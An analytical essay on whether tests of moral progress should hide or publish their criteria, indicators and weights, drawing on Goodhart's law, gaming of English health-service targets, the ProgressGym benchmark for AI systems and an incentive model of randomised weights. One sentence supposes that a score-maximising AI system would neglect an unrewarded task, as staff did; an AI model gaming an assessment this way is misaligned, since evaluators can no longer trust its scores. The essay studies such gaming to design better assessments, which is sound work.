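# Should the criteria used to judge moral progress be public or secret?

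## What is being judged, and which parts of the test can be hidden

Moral progress is improvement over time in what people believe about right and wrong, and in how they and their institutions treat others. The abolition of slavery is the standard example, and the emancipation of women is another. Anyone who wants to judge whether a society, an institution or an AI system has improved morally needs a test, and has to decide how much of it to reveal. Those being judged can work on passing a public test instead of improving, but keeping the test secret leaves the people it affects with nothing definite to argue with.

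### Why a judgement of progress needs a test

Many Enlightenment writers, and some of their nineteenth-century heirs, thought that humanity as a whole was progressing toward a goal. Hegel took history to be the unfolding of freedom and placed its latest stage in the Prussia of his own day. Few philosophers now defend anything like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes an emerging consensus that progress is merely possible, and that it is open-ended, local and non-linear. Philip Kitcher, for instance, understands it as repairing situations in which members of a group ignore one another's interests. On views like these, there is no finished ideal to measure against, so an assessor can only judge whether things have improved in some respect, and somebody has to specify which.

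In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Buchanan and Powell say that every claim of moral progress has a descriptive element, that a change occurred, and a normative element, that the change was for the better. Historians can settle the descriptive element for abolition by counting laws, ships and people in bondage, but these counts don't show that a world with fewer slaves is better. Judging that requires a *criterion*, a statement of what counts as moral improvement, such as fairer treatment of people without political power. The counts are *indicators*, observable facts that an assessor treats as evidence that a society meets the criterion.

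Outcomes can improve for reasons unrelated to people's moral capacities more easily than the example of abolition suggests. Homicide rates in Europe have fallen roughly fiftyfold over five and a half centuries, and almost everyone would call that an improvement. Suppose the decline began because kings monopolised violence and markets gave people selfish reasons to be peaceful. Buchanan and Powell would then call its early stages an improvement "from a moral point of view" but not moral progress in the robust sense, which requires that people exercise or improve their moral capacities. They do count the decline as a whole as moral progress, since many people now seem to have taken the norm against killing to heart. The verdict on the same fall in homicide can therefore depend on whether the criterion concerns outcomes or the moral capacities behind them.

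Measures of welfare have a similar weakness. *A Working Definition of Moral Progress* points out that average welfare can rise because a disease has killed the frail. Race and gender equality in the United States improved over several decades in which happiness, on some measures, hardly moved. Other indicators track what people say. In *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, Leach and colleagues (2023) looked for shifts over time in how words of moral concern are distributed relative to words for those three. This is evidence about language, and a society may talk more kindly than it acts. Schwitzgebel (2025) outlines an empirical test of whether societies improve morally, which allows for this gap by asking about expressed attitudes in case behaviour has not kept up with them.

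Buchanan and Powell also caution that saying women's legal position has improved is a local judgement. It doesn't establish that the society is better overall, because something else may have become worse, and there may be no common unit for comparing the two. An assessor who wants a single verdict on a whole institution still has to compare them, by giving each indicator a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts in the overall score. Choosing the weights looks like arithmetic, but it is as much a moral choice as choosing the criteria.

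### Goodhart's law and gaming

Cheating can also make an indicator misleading. Suppose a public housing office's criterion is that tenants with a grievance should get a remedy, and its indicator is the average number of days it takes to close a complaint. For years the indicator works well enough, because staff who take complaints seriously also deal with them promptly. Then the office starts publishing the figure every month and tying bonuses to it. Staff find that they can close a file by sending a form letter and inviting the tenant to open a new complaint. The average drops from forty days to ten, but no more tenants get a remedy than before.

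This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated with British monetary policy in mind. In the wording quoted in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it for control ...". The link between prompt closure and real remedies was such a regularity, and the bonus broke it. The staff were *gaming* the measure, which means raising the measured result without making the improvement it should show. Bevan and Hood define gaming more broadly, to include letting performance slide wherever no target applies.

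Bevan and Hood's material comes from the English health service of the early 2000s, which published star ratings for hospitals and put managers' jobs at risk over them. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. Twenty-five patients lost their vision over two years, and that is probably an undercount. Bevan and Hood list four situations that an overseer cannot tell apart when the figures show a target was met. Everything may be well. The improvement may be real but come from neglecting other work, as with the eye patients. Staff may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, as the housing office did with its form letters. Or someone may have altered the data.

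An indicator can fail even when nobody games it. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of height and basketball skill. The two generally go together, but the very tallest people are unlikely to be the very best players, so selecting on height alone will mislead. Secrecy can stop people from reacting to an indicator, but it cannot fix an indicator that was a poor guide from the start.

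### The layers of a test

Suppose an assessor judges a public institution once a year. The assessor has five criteria with four indicators each, and uses only four of the 20 indicators in any one assessment. One criterion might be fairer treatment of people without political power, with indicators such as the share of their complaints that end in a remedy and the share of adverse decisions that come with reasons. The assessor can reveal or conceal at least six things.

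| Layer | In the example | If the assessor hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Five statements of what counts as moral improvement | Managers do not know what they should be getting better at |
| Indicators | Twenty observable things that serve as evidence | Managers know the aims but not what the assessor looks at |
| Weights | Numbers that fix how much each indicator counts | Managers know what counts but not which gains count most |
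| Draw | The random choice of this year's four indicators | Managers know all 20 but not which four will matter |
| Timing | The date of the assessment and the period it covers | Managers know the content of the test but cannot prepare for the day |
| Results | The scores, the verdict and the working behind them | Outsiders cannot tell how the institution did, and perhaps its managers cannot either |

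Calling an assessment transparent therefore means very little unless we specify which layer is transparent. A school examination has a public syllabus, hidden questions, a published date and results that go to the candidate, and hardly anyone would call it a secret test. Manheim uses examinations as the obvious example of a secret metric that works, provided students know which subject will be tested. Otherwise, secrecy removes their motive to learn as well as their chance to cheat. In the table's terms, hiding indicators under known criteria differs from hiding the criteria, and an argument for one is not an argument for the other. Most of the debate about gaming concerns *opacity*, which means deliberately keeping those being judged uncertain about which indicators will count or how much. An assessor can create this uncertainty through the indicators, weights or draw while keeping the criteria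 fully public.

It also matters whom the assessor is hiding information from. If the list of indicators were public, the housing office's managers could game them, but its tenants could also object that the list leaves out damp or that a verdict is based on bad data. *Contestability* is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a criterion, an indicator or a verdict. Hiding information from managers usually reduces contestability for tenants too, because managers can read whatever tenants can read.

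An assessor can hide which indicators will count in two ways. With a fixed secret, the assessor picks four of 20 indicators, tells nobody, and uses the same four every year. With a random draw, the assessor publishes all 20 indicators and the selection rule, for example that every set of four is equally likely, and draws each year's four only after the year ends. Before the first assessment, managers cannot name the four under either method. Under the fixed secret, the other 16 indicators never count, and a single leak reveals every future test. Even without a leak, Manheim notes, secrecy tends to weaken as people receive rewards and work out what earned them. Under the draw, last year's four reveal nothing about this year's, because all 4,845 possible sets are still equally likely, and each indicator has a one-in-five chance of counting every year.

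Bevan and Hood compare this to a lottery, whose organisers can explain exactly how it works without enabling anyone to predict the numbers. Outsiders can check that such a draw followed its rule, and they can also argue about the rule itself. In the example, four indicators cannot cover five criteria, so at least one criterion goes unexamined every year. Under the simple draw, any given criterion is missed in about 38 percent of years. That figure would fall to 20 percent if the assessor instead chose four of the five criteria at random and then one indicator from each. People who care most about one criterion have good reason to prefer the second rule.

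Manheim distinguishes both of these from choosing the metric after all the results are in, which outsiders might confuse with a draw. If a person makes that choice freely, the managers could not have gamed it, but the assessor can favour a friend or punish an enemy. Fixing a randomisation procedure in advance removes that discretion. Manheim also describes random weights on known components. The running example is a special case of this, because using four of the 20 indicators gives the other 16 a weight of zero for the year.

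The last distinction is between temporary and permanent secrecy. An assessor may withhold the four indicators while the assessment is running, then publish them with the data and the calculations. Bevan and Hood recommend something close to this *retrospective transparency* for health targets. The tenants still cannot influence that year's choice of indicators, but they can dispute the verdict on its actual grounds, which permanent secrecy would prevent. This approach requires a fresh draw of indicators each year, because publishing a fixed set would also reveal next year's test.

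### ProgressGym, an early attempt to score AI systems

Researchers have tried to build a test of moral progress for AI systems, and it was almost entirely public at every layer. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that language models trained on today's opinions would repeat them to users and so entrench present moral mistakes. They wanted models that could learn from how human values had changed. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and used it to retrain Meta's Llama 3 models. This produced 18 models, a smaller and a larger one for each of the nine centuries, which represent the people of their time.

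A model answers 5,104 questions, many of them moral dilemmas, and its answers yield 19 numbers, one for each dimension of value. The closeness of two models is the cosine similarity of their two lists of numbers, which is high when the lists have the same profile. In one challenge, an AI system has to keep up with values as the centuries pass. In another, it has to anticipate where they will go next, and in a third, it talks with the simulated humans and shifts their values while they shift its own. The anticipation score gives extra credit for resembling later centuries, because it adds up, for each century, the system's best match among that century and all later ones. A resemblance to the twenty-first century can therefore count in every term of the sum, while a resemblance to the thirteenth can count at most once.

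The formula used by Qiu and colleagues contains a criterion, that later values are better. If Europe had restored slavery in the nineteenth century, a system that predicted this would have scored well for it. Qiu and colleagues call their approach strictly value-neutral because they assume nothing in advance about the direction of progress, but that seems wrong, or at least misleading. *Whither Moral Progress?* discusses the general objection that if progress is measured only by difference from one's current views, values that had changed at random would still appear to have advanced all along. The criterion therefore has to be based on something other than which values came later.

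Qiu and colleagues call their results "merely exploratory". Retraining a model on each century's preferences did about as well as extrapolating the trend, and which did better depended on the training method. The texts were 99.94 percent English, and the historical models had only a limited ability to reflect the value trends of their periods.

ProgressGym's code, data, models and scoring formula were all open, and anyone could submit new methods to its open leaderboard. A developer who cared only about rank could have trained a system on questions like those in the test. There is little sign that such gaming became a problem. The *ProgressGym* collection page lists some of the leaderboard's functions as under construction, and an archived copy of PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym-LeaderBoard*, probably from early 2025, shows three likes and a runtime error.

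Later work has mostly avoided scoring progress. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), which shares its lead author with ProgressGym, instead measures the loss of diversity in people's beliefs. In its mathematical model, one AI system and 100 users learn from each other, and if each side gives the other's stated confidence more than a tenth of full weight, the group is certain to settle on a false belief. The paper also reports that, in logs of real chatbot use, the diversity of what users wrote showed sudden and lasting drops after new GPT versions came out, along with some rises. Researchers can measure diversity without deciding which values are better, but for the same reason it cannot show whether anyone has improved.

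In August 2026 a survey, *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), still used ProgressGym as its example of alignment framed as moral progress. *Bounded Morality* (2026) defines progress more cleanly, as better performance against a fixed moral objective under fixed constraints, but leaves open who fixes the objective. Historical models have become a separate line of research. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained only on text from before its cutoff, whereas ProgressGym's models began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern internet text. The 1913 model is a tool for studying past values and does not rank anyone's values.

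The indicators have also drawn criticism. *Position* (2026) argues that current moral evaluations capture what models appear to value but not whether they can apply a principle to a particular case. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further, arguing that alignment cannot be measured precisely, because a benchmark requires developers to write down the true objective and they can write down only a proxy for it. It also warns that a widely used benchmark shapes what a field counts as progress, since developers keep optimising whatever already scores well.

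## The case for hiding the indicators

In 1830 the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham published the first volume of his *Constitutional Code*, a constitution he thought would suit any country. It required candidates for government posts to pass examinations, and Bentham did not want them to know which parts of a subject they would be asked about. Keeping this from them would make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". If candidates knew that the law exam would be about contracts, they would have less reason to study the rest of the law. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) quotes Bentham's passage as an early argument for opacity.

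Bentham did not favour secrecy in general. Bevan and Hood point out that his prison plans of the 1790s already included publishing how well managers had performed. Even in his examinations, candidates would know the subject in advance.

### The unseen paper

*Targets, inspections, and transparency* (Bevan and Hood, 2004) made a similar case about the English health service's star ratings. In the first two years of the ratings, managers knew the government's priorities and key targets, but not exactly how the Department of Health would score them. The Commission for Health Improvement, an inspectorate, then took over the ratings and published its list of targets during the year. Some people wanted it to publish every target, and how the ratings would be calculated, before the year began. Bevan and Hood objected to this proposal. Bevan had been a director at the Commission until September 2003.

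Bevan and Hood compared the demand to asking for every speed camera to carry a sign giving its hours of operation and the speed that triggers it. They also retold the story, probably apocryphal, of a Soviet nail factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. If the manager hadn't known whether the planners would count tonnes or nails, making a few giant nails would have been risky. Bevan and Hood wanted the health service to create similar uncertainty about its targets, and thought waiting times were an obvious place to start. Their model was the unseen examination, where students find it "safest" to cover the whole syllabus.

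The argument depends on that word. A student who revises half the syllabus may still do very well if the right questions come up. Revising all of it is safest, but it is the best plan only for a student who would mind a bad result more than they would enjoy a lucky one.

Bevan and Hood proposed more randomness only as one part of a mix of controls. An inspection date that everyone knows can lead an organisation to examine itself carefully, and surprise visits would lose that benefit. They also thought that managers who cannot tell what an assessor will look at may become fatalistic and treat the assessment as a lottery.

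A more recent commentary on health inspections in Kenya, *What Might Be Required for Inspections to Be Considered Fair?*, combines the two demands similarly. Always choosing the same indicators encourages organisations to boost those numbers just before a visit, so inspectors should be free to change the theme. But organisations should know beforehand what inspectors might judge them on, and whatever inspectors choose should relate to goals they have clearly communicated. None of these writers defends hiding the criteria themselves.

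### What managers did when they knew the targets

The star ratings condensed about 50 kinds of targets into a single score for each organisation, and a few key targets mattered most. For ambulance services, the key target was to reach 75 percent of immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The target had existed since 1996, but in 1999–2000 some services reached only 40 percent in time. It began to count heavily toward the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 percent.

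Some of that improvement was false. The Commission for Health Improvement found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts, the public bodies that run the services, had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. The number of responses normally falls unevenly as response time increases, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes. This strongly suggests that somebody had changed times of between eight and nine minutes to under eight.

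Trusts also had room to improve the figure without altering any times. They disagreed so much about what counted as life-threatening that the category covered under 10 percent of emergency calls in some trusts and over 50 percent in others. It was unclear when to start the clock. Some trusts were also strongly alleged to have moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would raise the overall percentage while rural patients waited longer. These problems lasted. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, whistle-blowers at one trust prompted an audit in 2006, which found that six of 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately. Some had changed the urgency of a call after the job was over.

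Hospital emergency departments had a target of dealing with patients within four hours. According to surveys by the British Medical Association, hospitals commonly drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while their performance was being measured. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed those ambulances in reaching other emergencies. Hospitals also had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some responded by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In 2004–05 the official figure for patients seen within four hours was 96 percent, but in a survey of patients it was 77 percent. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but probably not by enough to explain the whole gap.

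Waiting lists for operations had similar problems. The National Audit Office reported in 2001 that nine trusts had inappropriately adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following a mistaken procedure made some of the adjustments, while others looked deliberate. The Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts in 2002 and found deliberate misreporting at three and reporting errors at 19.

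Bevan and Hood put the share of organisations that gamed at between 7 and 33 percent across the studies they cite. The top of that range is the ambulance figure, and the bottom matches the three trusts out of 41. The range is not a sound estimate for the whole health service, because nobody audited the data systematically and most of the evidence emerged by chance or through inquiries into something else. Much of the data came from the organisations being assessed. Bevan and Hood suspect that people at the centre of government preferred not to look.

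Bevan and Hood also worry that gaming spreads. Many managers start out honest and broadly share the government's aims. If they report a miss while the hospital down the road adjusts its figures, they get the worse rating and learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage. Bevan and Hood compare this to Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. If they are right, the damage from a gameable indicator grows over time, so a low rate of gaming in the first year is not very reassuring.

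Still, the published targets very likely did some good. The share of patients who spent over four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004, and the National Audit Office found that patients were more satisfied as a result. By March 2003 almost nobody on the waiting lists in England had officially waited more than a year for an operation, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings. Bevan and Hood cannot tell how much of the improvement was genuine, but an assessor who hides the indicators to stop gaming risks losing a real incentive as well.

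It is hard to say how much of the gaming was due to publication. Three of the nine trusts in the 2001 report had been adjusting their waiting lists for about three years or more, so they must have begun before the star ratings existed. Ambulance managers had known about the eight-minute target for years. The evidence shows that managers game targets they know about when a lot depends on the result, but it doesn't show that they gamed less in the two years when they were unsure of the scoring.

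It does suggest which kinds of gaming secrecy could stop. Recording a response time of eight minutes and twenty seconds as seven fifty-nine helps a trust only if it knows that the target is eight minutes. Cancelling operations during the measurement period helps only if the trust knows the dates. But a trust willing to invent data can shorten all its response times without knowing the target, and an audit is a better defence against that.

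Ederer and colleagues collect similar cases from the United States. The magazine U.S. News ranks law schools by a published formula, and there is significant evidence that schools game it. Some have cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some have created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. In 2010 U.S. News signalled that it would no longer be fully transparent about its methods. Report cards for American doctors and hospitals encouraged them to avoid sick patients, and one study found that the report cards left patients worse off overall. Some legal scholars prefer vague standards to precise rules in tax law because people can arrange their affairs to fall just outside a precise rule.

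### When a secret indicator can work

Manheim is more specific about when secrecy will help. The people being assessed must understand the goal but be unable to guess the metric easily, and the assessor should not use the same metric repeatedly.

A clear goal matters because people who don't know what an assessor will measure will aim at whatever they think the assessor is most likely to reward. If the housing office's managers understand that the criterion is fairer treatment of tenants without political power, and roughly what that involves, their best guess at the hidden indicators will lead them to treat those tenants fairly. If the assessor has told them only to be "more ethical", they may spend the year on a mission statement. Many moral criteria are vaguer than an examination syllabus, so an assessor who hides the indicators has to explain the criteria unusually well.

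Manheim recommends an exercise called pre-gaming, in which the designers of a metric imagine how they would cheat it. If they find a weakness they cannot remove, secrecy is a reasonable defence, provided participants would not easily guess that the assessor is using the metric. Hiding the use of ambulance response times would have achieved little, because anyone who runs an ambulance service would guess that the government cares how fast ambulances arrive. Hiding the exact threshold might have achieved more. Some of the housing office's indicators would be harder to guess, such as the share of adverse decisions that come with reasons. New kinds of data can also help for a while because nobody expects them.

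If a secret metric is used repeatedly, people can gradually work out what it is from what gets rewarded. Real-time feedback helps them work it out faster, but they need feedback to improve. Manheim advises using a secret metric once and then replacing it, as examiners do when they write a new paper each year. This works for examinations because new questions are easy to write, but a new and valid indicator of moral improvement may take years to develop.

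Manheim also warns that secrecy creates a new way for the system to fail if the people who keep the secret are themselves judged on the results, or if participants can bribe or pressure them. Soviet inspectors were judged by much the same indicators as the factories they supervised, and Bevan and Hood cite historians who found that the inspectors tolerated gaming and sometimes encouraged it. A minister who has promised shorter waiting times is in a similar position. When the indicators are public, an outsider can at least notice that a figure looks too good, as with the spike at eight minutes.

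All of this applies to an assessor who wants to change behaviour. Secrecy is much easier for one who only wants to find out what happened and has no need to tell the subjects. The writers whose language Leach and colleagues analysed for signs of moral concern presumably did not know that anyone would score it, so they could not have tailored it to the score. Historians of moral progress are usually in this position, but regulators almost never are.

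### Two tasks and a coin toss

The examination is only an analogy, and it does not show how much uncertainty an assessor needs or what the drawbacks of that uncertainty are. Ederer and colleagues built a mathematical model that can be used to answer both questions. It describes an employer and a worker, but it fits the housing office well enough.

Suppose a manager divides effort between two tasks, getting remedies for people who complain and giving people reasons for adverse decisions. Call the effort on complaints e₁ and the effort on reasons e₂. The assessor cannot see effort. What the assessor sees is measured performance on each task, which equals effort plus some random error, and the manager's pay depends on it. The model has three important assumptions:

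- One task is more costly for the manager than the other, and only the manager knows which.
- The manager dislikes risk.
- The assessor wants both tasks done, and does not regard a lot of one as a full substitute for the other.

For a manager who finds complaints easier, the burden of effort is ½(e₁ + λe₂)², where λ is the burden of the harder task relative to the easier one. In the example below, λ is 1.2, so this manager finds reasons 20 percent more burdensome than complaints. For a manager who finds reasons easier, the burden is ½(1.2e₁ + e₂)². The assessor thinks the two kinds of manager are equally likely.

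Suppose a published pay scale gives 1 for each unit of performance on either task. A manager who finds complaints easier earns the same from both tasks, but effort on reasons costs 20 percent more, so the manager puts none into reasons. With e₂ at zero, the total cost is ½e₁², and one more unit of effort costs e₁. The manager stops when this reaches the pay rate of 1, having put 1 unit of effort into complaints and 0 into reasons, at a total cost of ½. A manager who finds reasons easier does the reverse.

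The obvious remedy is to pay more for the harder task. If reasons pay 1.2 and complaints pay 1, a manager who finds complaints easier does equally well from either task, and Ederer and colleagues assume, generously to transparent schemes, that such a manager will then choose the balance the assessor prefers. But the assessor doesn't know which task is harder for this manager. The best hope is to publish a menu of two contracts and let managers sort themselves:

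- Contract A pays 1 for complaints and 1.2 for reasons. It is for managers who find complaints easier.
- Contract B pays 1.2 for complaints and 1 for reasons. It is for managers who find reasons easier.

A manager who finds complaints easier and takes contract A, as intended, earns 1 at an effort cost of 0.5, for a gain of 0.5. If the same manager takes contract B and works only on complaints, effort rises to 1.2 and the manager earns 1.44 at an effort cost of 0.72, for a gain of 0.72. The manager therefore takes contract B and ignores reasons. The other kind of manager takes contract A for the same reason and ignores complaints.

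The assessor could try adding a fixed bonus to contract A. The bonus would have to be at least 0.22 to attract managers who find complaints easier. But managers who find reasons easier already prefer A by 0.22, and the bonus would strengthen that preference. To get them to choose B, the assessor would have to make B the more generous contract by 0.22, which is incompatible with making A more generous.

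Changing the pay rates doesn't help either. A contract that gets one kind of manager to work on both tasks has to pay extra for the task that manager finds hard. The other kind of manager finds that task easy, so the contract is worth more to them than to the manager it is meant for. This is true of both contracts, so at least one kind of manager always does better by taking the contract meant for the other. Ederer and colleagues use this to prove that no menu of published linear contracts, which pay a fixed rate per unit on each task, gets both kinds of manager to work on both tasks. The result holds even when managers find one task only slightly harder than the other, with λ at 1.001.

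Now suppose the assessor promises to toss a fair coin at the end of the year. If it lands heads, the manager gets 2.2 per unit on complaints and nothing for reasons. If it lands tails, the two rates are swapped. The manager knows all of this in advance except how the coin will land.

How the manager responds depends on how much they dislike risk, which the model measures with a number r. At r = 0, the manager is indifferent to risk and would give up an even chance of winning 1 or nothing only for a certain 0.50 or more. At r = 1, they would accept a certain 0.38. Random measurement errors also create risk, but it drops out of the calculation because it does not depend on how the manager divides the effort.

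Take a manager who finds complaints easier, and write S for e₁ + 1.2e₂. An extra unit of effort costs S on complaints and 1.2S on reasons. The manager values extra money more after a toss that leaves them poorer, so let q be the share of that value that falls on heads, and 1 − q the share that falls on tails. At the best choice of efforts, the value of a little more work on each task equals its cost:

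2.2q = S (complaints)

2.2(1 − q) = 1.2S (reasons)

Adding the two lines gives 2.2 = 2.2S, so S = 1. The total cost of effort is therefore ½, the same as under the published pay scale. Dividing the second line by the first gives (1 − q)/q = 1.2, so an extra unit of money must be worth 1.2 times as much to the manager after tails as after heads.

In this model, that ratio depends on the difference in pay between the two outcomes, which is 2.2(e₁ − e₂). The condition is

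exp[2.2r(e₁ − e₂)] = 1.2

and with r = 1 it gives e₁ − e₂ = ln(1.2)/2.2, or about 0.083. Putting that into e₁ + 1.2e₂ = 1 gives 2.2e₂ = 0.917. Effort on reasons is then about 0.42 and effort on complaints about 0.50.

On average this manager gets about 1.10 after heads and 0.92 after tails. Because they are poorer after tails, they value extra money 20 percent more then, which exactly offsets how much harder they find working on reasons. A manager who finds reasons easier makes the mirror-image choice. The assessor gets fairly balanced work from both managers, with the same burden of effort as before, without learning which type each one is.

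### How much depends on risk aversion

The gap between the two efforts in this example is 0.083 divided by r, so managers who are more averse to risk balance their work more evenly, and those who hardly mind risk don't balance it at all.

| Risk aversion (r) | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
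| 0.083 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 0 |

A manager whose risk aversion is below about 0.083 ignores the harder task, just as under the published scale. Such a manager would still accept 0.49 for certain instead of an even chance of 1 or nothing, but dislikes risk too little to justify the extra effort. Someone indifferent to risk cares only about average pay, which is 1.1 per unit for either task, and so does only the easier one. An AI system that maximises its expected score would do the same.

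The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the assessor doubles the rate to 4.4 per unit, risk aversion only has to exceed about 0.021 for the manager to work on both tasks, because the manager now loses more by losing the toss. The English system, under which managers could lose their jobs, might well have had stakes high enough for opacity to work. But harsh penalties also gave managers a reason to falsify data, which is impossible in the model. An assessor who raises the stakes to make uncertainty effective could get better-balanced work but more falsified data.

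### When it is better to publish the weights

Ederer and colleagues also prove that the coin toss does worse than a suitable published contract whenever one of the model's main assumptions fails. One assumption, discussed above, is that the manager is averse enough to risk. Another is that the assessor doesn't know which task is harder for this manager; an assessor who knows can pay more for that task. If both tasks are equally hard, equal published rates are enough, and the coin toss only adds risk.

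Opacity also does worse when the assessor doesn't care enough about balance. In the model, the assessor values the weaker of the two efforts δ times as much as the stronger. If δ is 2, the weighted average of the two efforts is 0.44 under the coin toss and 0.33 under the published scale. If δ is 1, so that the assessor cares only about total effort, the average is 0.46 under the coin toss and 0.50 under the published scale. In general, opacity does better only when the assessor's preference for balance is stronger than the manager's preference for the easier task.

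This condition is plausible for moral criteria. Few people would say that an institution had improved morally if it gave excellent reasons for its decisions but ignored complaints. But some pairs of indicators under the same criterion are nearly interchangeable, and forcing managers to balance those achieves little.

Even when opacity works, it exposes the manager to more risk, and the assessor has to pay for that. In the example with r = 1, the coin toss itself costs only about 0.004, but measurement error costs more. Under the published scale, the manager's pay depends on two measures at a rate of 1 each, and errors in one partly cancel errors in the other. Under the coin toss, pay depends on one measure at a rate of 2.2, so a single error matters much more. If the errors are independent and δ is 2, the coin toss stops being better than the equal-rate scale once the standard deviation of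 the error exceeds about 0.27. That is roughly half the effort the assessor is trying to measure on each task, which is only around 0.5. Many indicators of moral improvement could be at least that noisy.

For the same reason, opacity works well when measurements are accurate, or when both measures share the same errors, which would not cancel anyway. It also works well when the two tasks are almost equally hard, since a little uncertainty is then enough. In the limiting cases that Ederer and colleagues analyse, the assessor does almost as well as if the manager had no private information.

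They extend the model to many tasks, with each manager disliking one of them. Drawing fewer tasks pushes managers more strongly toward balance, but the assessment then depends on fewer noisy measures. If an assessor draws four of 20 indicators, their formula implies that managers will neglect the disliked task completely when they find it more than about 6.3 times as burdensome as the others, however risk-averse they are. If the assessor draws ten of the 20, that limit falls to about 2.1. In this model, drawing fewer indicators therefore strengthens the incentive for balance as well as reducing the amount of measurement needed.

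The impossibility result for published contracts depends on the two tasks competing closely for the manager's effort, though Ederer and colleagues show that the result still holds if the tasks compete a little less closely. But if work on complaints hardly affects how tiring it is to work on reasons, a manager would do some of each under equal published rates, because the first hour on reasons is easier than the tenth hour on complaints. Opacity is therefore most useful where one team with a fixed number of hours has to do everything.

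The assessor publishes both tasks, both rates and the odds, so only the result of the coin toss is unknown. Bevan and Hood's later remedy works the same way. The model therefore doesn't directly support keeping a fixed list of indicators secret. Ederer and colleagues do find that work is even more balanced when the assessor chooses between the two pay scales after seeing the results. The assessor then saves money by rewarding the task the manager has neglected, and managers who foresee this neglect it less. But a real assessor might also use that freedom to favour some managers over others.

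The model also leaves out more complicated published contracts. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that for any scheme with a coin toss, there is a published, nonlinear contract that gives managers the same incentives and costs the assessor less, because nobody bears the risk of the toss. In the example, if there were no measurement error, the assessor could pay 1.1 per unit on both tasks and deduct a penalty that grows with the gap between them. With the right penalty, managers would choose the same 0.50 and 0.42. Ederer and colleagues reply that such contracts are hard to describe and understand, and they cite experiments in which people facing complex incentives made worse choices. That is a good practical reason to prefer the coin toss, but a simple published rule, such as one that limits the overall score to a little above the worst indicator, might be nearly as effective without any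 secrecy.

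## The case for public criteria

Bentham wanted candidates to be unsure which parts of the law an examiner would ask about, but he wanted everyone to know the law. He wrote in *Of Promulgation of the Laws* that people can obey a law only if they know it, and that a government may still fail to make a law known even if it announces it in the streets with trumpets.

There are three main reasons to expect similar openness from a test of moral progress. People deserve to know what an assessor will judge them by. People affected by a test may notice mistakes that its designers missed. On one theory, open discussion is also part of what makes a change count as progress.

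### Fair notice

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. The list in *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) includes keeping rules from the people who must follow them, making rules retroactive, demanding the impossible, changing the rules too often, and announcing one set of rules while applying another. Fuller thought these failures were insulting as well as inefficient. The Catholic University of America's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"* quotes him as saying that to judge someone by unpublished laws is "to convey to him your indifference to his powers of self-determination".

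In *Publicity and the Rule of Law*, Celano distinguishes a practical reason for publishing laws from a reason of justice. In practice, a rule cannot guide people who have never heard of it. It is also unjust to punish someone for breaking a rule they could not reasonably have known about. Celano compares such punishment to entrapment, since the person never had a real choice. Celano says other considerations can outweigh either reason.

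The point about justice applies only to rules that somebody laid down, such as an eight-minute limit for ambulances to arrive, which nobody could work out by reflection. A housing manager who throws away tenants' complaints has little excuse for not knowing that it's wrong, even if nobody has said so. Fair notice therefore matters most for new or disputed criteria and least for those everyone already accepts. A test of moral progress will probably include some new or disputed criteria, because a society that is improving morally is often adopting standards that many of its members didn't hold before.

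The case for public criteria also depends on what happens to people who fail to meet them. A regulator who dismisses a manager for failing to meet an undisclosed criterion treats the manager unjustly, whereas a historian who judges Victorian landlords by today's standards does them no injustice, because the judgment has no effect on them.

Managers whose jobs depend on an assessment should therefore know its criteria. It is less clear that they need to know the indicators. The state has to publish its criminal laws, but it doesn't have to tell suspects what evidence detectives will look for. Similarly, the share of adverse decisions that come with reasons is mostly evidence of whether managers are giving reasons, which they already know they should do. But fairness requires the assessor to publish thresholds, because they are in effect rules. If an ambulance trust loses a star for taking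 eight minutes and one second, the rule is to arrive within eight minutes. Hiding the threshold might have made it harder to game, but it would also have penalised people for missing a target they didn't know. Weights fall between indicators and thresholds. Managers can know what to do without knowing exactly how much each part counts, though they would have a fair complaint if one indicator turned out to decide everything.

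Fuller thought a legislature might have to hide the details of funding for a new weapon, but he could imagine no emergency that would justify hiding a law that created a new crime (quoted in Benjamin, 2017, *The Many Faces of Secrecy*). Citizens have to adjust their conduct to a criminal law but not to a law that funds a weapon.

The result of a draw is like the weapons budget in this respect. If all 20 indicators are published, managers already know what they should be doing, and if they knew which four were drawn this year, they would learn only what they could get away with neglecting. If the assessor draws the four after the year ends, nobody has kept a secret from managers during the year, because the assessor didn't know the result either.

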